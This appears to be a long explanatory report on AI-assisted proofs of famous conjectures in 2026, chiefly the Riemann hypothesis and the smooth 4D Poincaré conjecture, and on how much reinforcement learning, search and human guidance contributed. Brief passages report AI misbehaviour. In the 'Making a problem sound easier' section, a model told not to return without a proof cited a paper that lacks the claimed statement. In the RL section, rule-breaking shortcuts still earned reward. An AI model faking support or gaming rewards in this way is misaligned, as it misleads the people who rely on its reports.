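The full Riemann hypothesis is easiest to state by comparing the primes with a random model, in which each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected in this model by no more than about √n, the normal size of a statistical fluctuation. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in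 1859, and thousands of published results assume it.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, together with the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version, which had grown to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

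The note outlines the main idea, which starts from Stepanov's method. Mathematicians had used this method to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation. The method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions.

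Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. As the argument includes more primes, the chain grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the sum over them. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an annotated guide to the reactions (Torres, 2026).

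This proof took more than a single prompt, unlike most of OpenAI's October proofs. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that an expert guided Claude through months of repeated work, but the timeline in Alpöge's note is shorter, from October 6 to November 16. The proof would probably count as a collaboration on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, even though the central idea apparently came from the model.

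Independent checks went quickly. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written kernel also accepts them.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a shorter Lean proof on November 25. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and another edition meant for reading has about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition. Almost all of the original proof's lines were unnecessary, so its length is little evidence that people couldn't have found the argument.

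Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is trying to rewrite the proof as ordinary mathematics. His draft of November 22, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. The upper bound is the hard part. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but the draft doesn't fully prove any of them. He has also worked out the simplest case of the construction in full. People can now follow the outline of the proof, but they still rely on Lean for the most difficult parts.

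A human proof would be the best possible evidence that the result was within human reach. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft of such a proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, however, readers had used AI models to find problems in it, and Vakil added a note saying so. Unless Masullo can repair the draft, it shows only that people were still making serious attempts.

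The Riemann hypothesis has the strongest record of failed human attempts of the five. Generations of leading mathematicians worked on it, and they knew exactly what they were trying to prove. The result is new, and the proof's chain of theta lifts seems to be a new idea, although that judgement rests largely on Alpöge's note. It is harder to say how much the proof adds beyond settling the most famous question in mathematics, because most of the consequences already followed from the October theorem. The method might be the most important part of the proof, if people manage to extract it.

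### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The ordinary four-dimensional sphere consists of all points at distance 1 from a fixed point in five-dimensional space. Topologists consider another space equivalent to this sphere if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. Smooth equivalence is stricter, since the map and its inverse must also have well-defined derivatives everywhere. The function x³ is smooth, for example, but its inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero because its tangent there is vertical. An exotic sphere is a space that is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Proving that one exists requires showing that no map between the two spaces is a smooth equivalence.

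John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956. In 1982, Michael Freedman proved that every four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as the sphere is continuously equivalent to it. The smooth Poincaré conjecture says that if such a space is smooth, it is also smoothly equivalent to the sphere. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026, which run to about 465 pages.

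The main paper follows a programme that people had developed. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Kim Morrison (2026) recalls defining a tool called the lasagna module with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. A lasagna filling is a surface inside a four-dimensional space from which some small balls have been removed. The surface meets each ball in a set of closed loops, which may be knotted or linked. Each set of loops gets a label from Khovanov homology, an algebraic theory that helps tell knots apart. The module is the collection of all such fillings, with rules for treating some of them as equal. If two spaces are smoothly equivalent, their modules must match, so a mismatch proves that two spaces are not smoothly equivalent.

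OpenAI's model built surfaces from pairs of parallel tori (the surfaces of doughnuts) with opposite orientations. It then showed that these surfaces are independent in the module, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This independence distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere. The paper also argues that even after one cuts a ball out of such a space, what remains does not fit smoothly inside the ordinary sphere.

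The Lean proof takes a different route. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that it counts nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions of equations from geometry and physics, to show that one particular space is not smoothly equivalent to the standard four-dimensional sphere. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' other claims, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) confirms that the formal statement negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib's statement.

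The Lean proof takes a different route from the lasagna argument, so it is no evidence that the argument works. Morrison joked that the argument might be "nonsense" and immediately set up a public project to formalise it. The concern is reasonable, because a paper that Torres cites shows that another of OpenAI's Lean proofs, about the Navier–Stokes equations, doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanied.

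The disproof is new, but the lasagna route is, at least in outline, the least surprising idea among the five results. Morrison was excited because it followed the programme. Morrison, Walker and Wedrich introduced the modules in 2019, and specialists who work with the modules could plausibly have found the exotic spheres within some years. It is too early to say the same about the monopole route, since specialists began examining the papers only on December 5. Morrison called the conjecture the "last great problem of geometric topology", which leaves little doubt about its significance.

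### Does long resistance prove that people couldn't solve a problem?

| Result | Years open | Novelty | Evidence that it was beyond human reach | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | 87 | New idea, old algebra | Fairly strong | High |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Over 160 | New connection between known methods | Mixed | Very high |
| Unique Games | 24 | New and unfamiliar code | Strong for the code, weak for the theorem | High |
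| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | Apparently a new idea, barely understood | Strongest of the five | Very high |
| Smooth Poincaré, four dimensions | 44, since Freedman | New spaces, partly through a human programme | Weak to moderate | High |

The number of years a problem stays open is a poor guide on its own to whether it was beyond human reach, because the available tools change. The Jacobian counterexample needs only old algebra, so mathematicians could in principle have found it at any time since 1939, and their 87 years of failure are quite informative. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was open for twice as long, but its proof uses techniques that living mathematicians pioneered, so people had only a short time in which they could have found that particular proof.

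What people were trying to do also matters. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that belief in the unit distance conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. Calegari's remark about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis points to a similar blind spot. In such cases, the problem stayed open for decades partly because people were looking in the wrong place. A shared blind spot does limit what people will find over a few years, but a single mathematician who doubts the consensus can remove it, whereas nobody can simply decide to understand most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

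For this reason, the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a result that people would not have proved in reasonable time. Its proof combines a very wide range of theories, and mathematicians were certainly working on the problem. But even this case isn't conclusive, because somebody may yet find a short proof, as Moshkovitz hopes to see for Unique Games. That would suggest that people had been closer to a proof than they seemed.

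### Can people learn from a proof that nobody understands?

People can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, much as Go players could try AlphaGo's moves in their own games before they fully understood them. Every paper that assumed the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function or for Dirichlet L-functions can now drop the assumption. Lean users have already combined the new proof with an older formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors.

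Using a theorem this way is more like knowing who won a game than learning to play better. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to apply AlphaZero's concepts to new puzzles. A mathematician would do the equivalent by using the idea behind a proof to prove something else.

By this standard, the Jacobian counterexample is easy to learn from. Tao reduced it to a few pages, and other mathematicians can look for further examples by multiplying other kinds of polynomial. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also seems learnable, since specialists could explain it within two weeks and, as Leech and colleagues note, a follow-up paper appeared the same month. Moshkovitz wrote after her first evening with the Unique Games proof that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", but she had mostly just ruled out possibilities for what the strange code was.

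The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case. Mathematicians had already accepted proofs that nobody fully understood, including the classification of finite simple groups. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification. But people wrote those papers, so somebody could once explain and teach each part. When Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released, even he could not explain large parts of it.

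That may change fairly soon. Sernau cut the code by more than 99% in five days, and Rubinstein produced the first 164 pages of his exposition one day after the announcement. Both used AI, much as Moshkovitz used Astra to read the Unique Games paper. Aaronson, however, expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Until they do, the theorem is useful to many mathematicians, but they cannot apply the chain of theta lifts as a strategy for other problems.

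## Did reinforcement learning produce the new ideas?

AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas must have come from self-play and search, because it never studied human games. When a language model proves a famous conjecture, the ideas could also have come from its training text or from the people who guided it.

To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers have to compare a model with and without it. They have done this mainly with models much weaker than the ones that proved the famous conjectures. The comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning makes good solutions far more likely, especially when combined with search. There is less evidence that it teaches a model ideas it could not have produced before.

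### Four sources of an idea

A new proof can draw on four sources. Pretraining, the initial training on text, gives a model definitions, theorems and techniques. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Search with an evaluator, which scores candidate answers, can improve the results without changing the model. People choose the problem, write the program skeleton or the scoring program, suggest strategies and select among the answers.

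| System | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Search with an evaluator | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Mostly how to write code | None during the search | About a million scored programs | Wrote the skeleton, spotted the symmetry |
| AlphaEvolve | Code and optimisation methods | None during the search, earlier amount undisclosed | Thousands of scored programs | Wrote the evaluator and starting program, gave hints |
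| AlphaProof | Text, then human proofs from Mathlib | Central, including training on single problems | Tree search checked by Lean | Translated the contest problems |
| OpenAI's internal reasoning models | Broad, details undisclosed | Used, amount undisclosed | Usually one agent per problem in October 2026 | Chose the problems; most prompts undisclosed |
| Alpöge's work with Claude | Much of modern number theory | Contribution unknown | Lean checked the proof | Alpöge guided the work for weeks or months |

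FunSearch's 512-point cap set shows that a system can find something new without any learning during the search. AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence because reinforcement learning may have shaped Gemini before the search. Outsiders can't separate the first two sources for the proofs of late 2026.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news page, reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who should get its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's president said the prize rules predate AI.

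### Training on a single open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared learning and search on the same problems. The system, TTT-Discover, applies test-time reinforcement learning to one open problem at a time. It starts with gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 programs, most of which try to improve a construction by numerical optimisation. An evaluator scores the results, and the model trains on them before the next round. A run costs about $500.

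Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a good average, which is the wrong goal when one record is enough. Suppose a cautious strategy always scores 0.9, while a risky one scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The cautious strategy has a far better average, but only the risky one can beat a record of 0.95. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the score and β controls how much the best attempts count. In this example, the risky strategy wins if β is above about 23. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes along, because a large value makes early training unstable.

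The search part selects which earlier solution to improve next. Much like AlphaZero's tree search, it favours promising solutions but gives a bonus to those it has rarely built on. It rates each solution by the best result that came from it, rather than the average.

For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the frozen model 25,600 independent attempts, as many as TTT-Discover makes. They also ran OpenEvolve, the open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and number of attempts.

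| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model, independent attempts | Frozen model with OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover did best on all three, although AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.961 on the last. But on the overlap problem, independent attempts by the frozen model also beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's, achieving about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record. OpenEvolve's long prompts left many answers unfinished, which may have lowered its results.

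With test-time training, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.380932 on the overlap problem, which is worse than the larger model's result without training. On the two autocorrelation problems, the smaller model with test-time training did better than the larger one without it, so neither a larger model nor more training consistently gave the better result.

TTT-Discover also searches differently from the two frozen versions, so these tests do not isolate the effect of learning. A separate test does isolate it, using the task of writing a program that runs a calculation as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

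| | No reuse of earlier solutions | Reuse of earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone made almost no difference. Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60%, and adding training cut it by another 42%. Of the four versions, only the one with both beat the human program. Training for a good average score, the usual objective, gave 1,986 microseconds with reuse, hardly better than reuse without training. These figures apparently come from one run of each version, and the task isn't mathematical, but the differences are large.

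Because gpt-oss-120b was already a reasoning model, the experiment measures what additional reinforcement learning contributes. It also provides little evidence about where new mathematical ideas come from. On the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover began with gradient-based optimisation and moved on to linear programming, following an earlier paper. It made its final gains by concentrating on the constraints closest to being violated. A specialist would recognise these as sensible steps.

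In October 2026, *Evolving in Thought Space* proposed training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the solutions. The training therefore improves the choice of strategy. Like TTT-Discover, this method needs a score that can improve gradually, which proofs usually don't provide because they are either right or wrong. AlphaProof addresses this by training on easier variants of a problem.

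### Does training extend what a model can solve?

A standard way to test this is to give a trained model and its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, many attempts at the same problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost always fail on the first, but has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises p to one half, the model succeeds far more often, but on a problem the base model could already solve.

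*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. A plausible reason is that a model learns only from attempts that earn a reward, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no signal about what to change, and these are the problems that call for a new idea. The paper's remedy is a curriculum that leads the model from easier problems to harder ones.

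*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared the reasoning of several small models before and after training, using problems that only the trained version solved, although the base model had finished its answer. Two AI readers checked whether either solution contained a principle or method that was missing from the other. They found one in an estimated 46% of the trained models' solutions and 50% of the base models' failed attempts. The trained models were right more often, but they did not introduce more new principles or methods. The readers knew which solution came from the trained model, and small models working on textbook-style problems may behave differently from the models that solve open problems.

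*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite in an artificial setting, where a model rewrites strings of symbols according to fixed rules. The hardest problems required shortcuts because the usual method exceeded the length limit. The base model found almost no complete solutions even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model reliably found them within 16. Some shortcuts could break the rules and still earn the reward, so the researchers also had to check the individual steps.

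Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a model's reach, at least in simple settings. But what counts as within reach depends on the number of attempts allowed. A base model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by luck. If that would take 10^30 attempts, it makes little sense to say that the base model already had the proof. So for hard problems, a large enough increase in the probability of success is, in practice, equivalent to a new ability.

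### First Proof and the problem of retrieval

A model might also solve a problem by retrieving a proof from its training text. To rule this out, the First Proof project uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research without yet publishing the answers (*First Proof*, 2026). Eleven mathematicians released ten such questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

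Even this precaution was imperfect. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet* reported that publicly available models solved only Problems 9 and 10, and that a nearly identical proof for Problem 9 already existed. A sketch of the proof for Problem 1 had also been online, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

| Date (2026) | System | Solved, out of 10 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
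| February | Public models | 2 | The organisers |
| February | OpenAI's internal model | 5 | OpenAI, with advice from experts |
| February | Aletheia | 6, one disputed | Experts consulted by Google |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | Blind referees |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6, with one problem unanswered | Blind referees |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | Blind referees |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | Blind referees |
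| October | Humanize | 0 | Blind referees |

The February results led to disputes over grading and human help. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim about Problem 2 after experts had examined the proof. Its researchers had asked the model to expand proofs after expert feedback, picked the best of several attempts, and sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies. The rules did not allow human mathematical input, and it is hard to say whether advice to retry a strategy counts.

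*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's agent Aletheia generated its solutions without human intervention, though people chose between the answers of two versions of the agent. On Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted the solution. All seven essentially agreed about the mathematics, but two wanted more detail on a sketchy step about smoothing a surface. Aletheia also solved Problem 7, which a 2023 book had listed as open, using about ten times as much computing as it had needed for any earlier problem.

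OpenAI's account suggests that further training may have helped its model solve more problems. The company was still training the model when the problems appeared. The model solved two at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued. But people also made more attempts and learned which strategies looked promising, which could also explain the improvement. OpenAI did not say what kind of training it used.

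The organisers ran the next round themselves and gave each system up to 24 hours without human input. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes results that range from near-copying to real originality. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had worked on for about four years. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". All three correct solutions followed his published proof, and two reused its labels without citing it. The models adapted a proof that already contained the main idea of the answer, but they did not retrieve the answer itself, since nobody had published one.

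The outcome was different for Problem 5, which asks whether a heat equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil, a program that makes many calls to language models, mostly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, found a different proof with a somewhat stronger intermediate result. The referees judged it novel and essentially flawless. With a single prompt, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed because it misquoted a theorem at the crucial step. The successful attempt cost $313 and the failed one $11.

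So the new proof depended on search as well as on what the model had learned. But search doesn't always help. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself, while MerLean, a program also built around it, solved four, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Both, like ProofCouncil, had web access, so they could look for related proofs even though the answers were unpublished.

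### Making a problem sound easier

Barreto and Price's work on Erdős problems suggests that a model can have abilities it doesn't normally use. GPT-5.2 did better when they made a problem sound easy than when they told it the problem was open. Barreto described the tactic to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting" the model. The weights were the same in both cases, so the wording can't have taught the model any mathematics.

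Calling a problem "open" probably makes the model less likely to attempt a proof, because text about open problems seldom contains a solution. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to stop early on questions that look hopeless. Either way, a failed attempt can be a poor guide to what a model can do.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a similar effect in Qwen3, where a short opening such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. If so, part of what training adds must be a better way to start an answer.

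However, Barreto and Price did not run a controlled test. Price's repeated checks with fresh copies of the chatbot were also a form of search, so the wording may be only partly responsible for the result. Pressing a model to succeed also carries a risk. In First Proof's June round, the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included an instruction not to return without a complete proof. On Problem 4, the model cited an earlier paper for the statement it was supposed to prove, but that paper does not contain the statement.

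### Recombination or invention?

The models may be recombining known tools, and most of the evidence fits this reading. The unit distance counterexample used towers of fields from the 1960s, the quasi-Riemann proof joined existing methods, and TTT-Discover improved its bounds with standard optimisation. A model can try many more combinations than a person would, and keep going when most of them fail. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen in February had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics".

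The other reading is that recombination at this level is most of what mathematicians call invention. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." The statements that First Proof's contributors wrote before the June test support this reading. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński described the example that solves their problem as "a remix of the additive group on the rational numbers". Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed a problem about weighted coin flips, said that their main new idea was to notice a connection with a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved some new cases in another way.

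The second reading is more convincing as an account of mathematics. If using familiar parts disqualified a proof, much human work would fail too. The code in the Unique Games proof is also hard to dismiss as a familiar combination, since an expert who had spent years on the problem found it alien. But breadth and patience may explain much of the models' success, as the first reading holds, and these could come from pretraining and computing power as easily as from reinforcement learning. Even a construction that goes beyond what experts expected doesn't show which part of the training made it possible.

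### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct test would give a base model and its trained version the same open problems and the same total amount of computing, rather than the same number of attempts, because reasoning models tend to write much longer answers. The base model would first need some training on worked examples so that it finished its proofs. Neither version would have web access, and Lean would check the results. If the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, reinforcement learning would mainly have reduced the computing needed to find proofs. If the gap stayed the same or widened, reinforcement learning would have expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and experts could then compare the proofs without knowing which version wrote them.

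The choice of problems also matters. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random from mathematicians' papers, so its test isn't limited to problems that someone expects a model to solve. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and its first study tried seven configurations on all of them. But OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried for the October release. At that rate, a model would solve about five of the 82, which is too few to compare two versions reliably.

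A larger test would be expensive. Leech and colleagues put the cost of one October result at $100 or more, so 1,000 attempts at a single problem could cost $100,000. Outsiders also lack the right models. They can download open-weight models such as Kimi K3, but Humanize, which uses Kimi K3, solved none of First Proof's October problems (First Proof, 2026). For now, only the companies that trained the strongest models can run the test on important problems.
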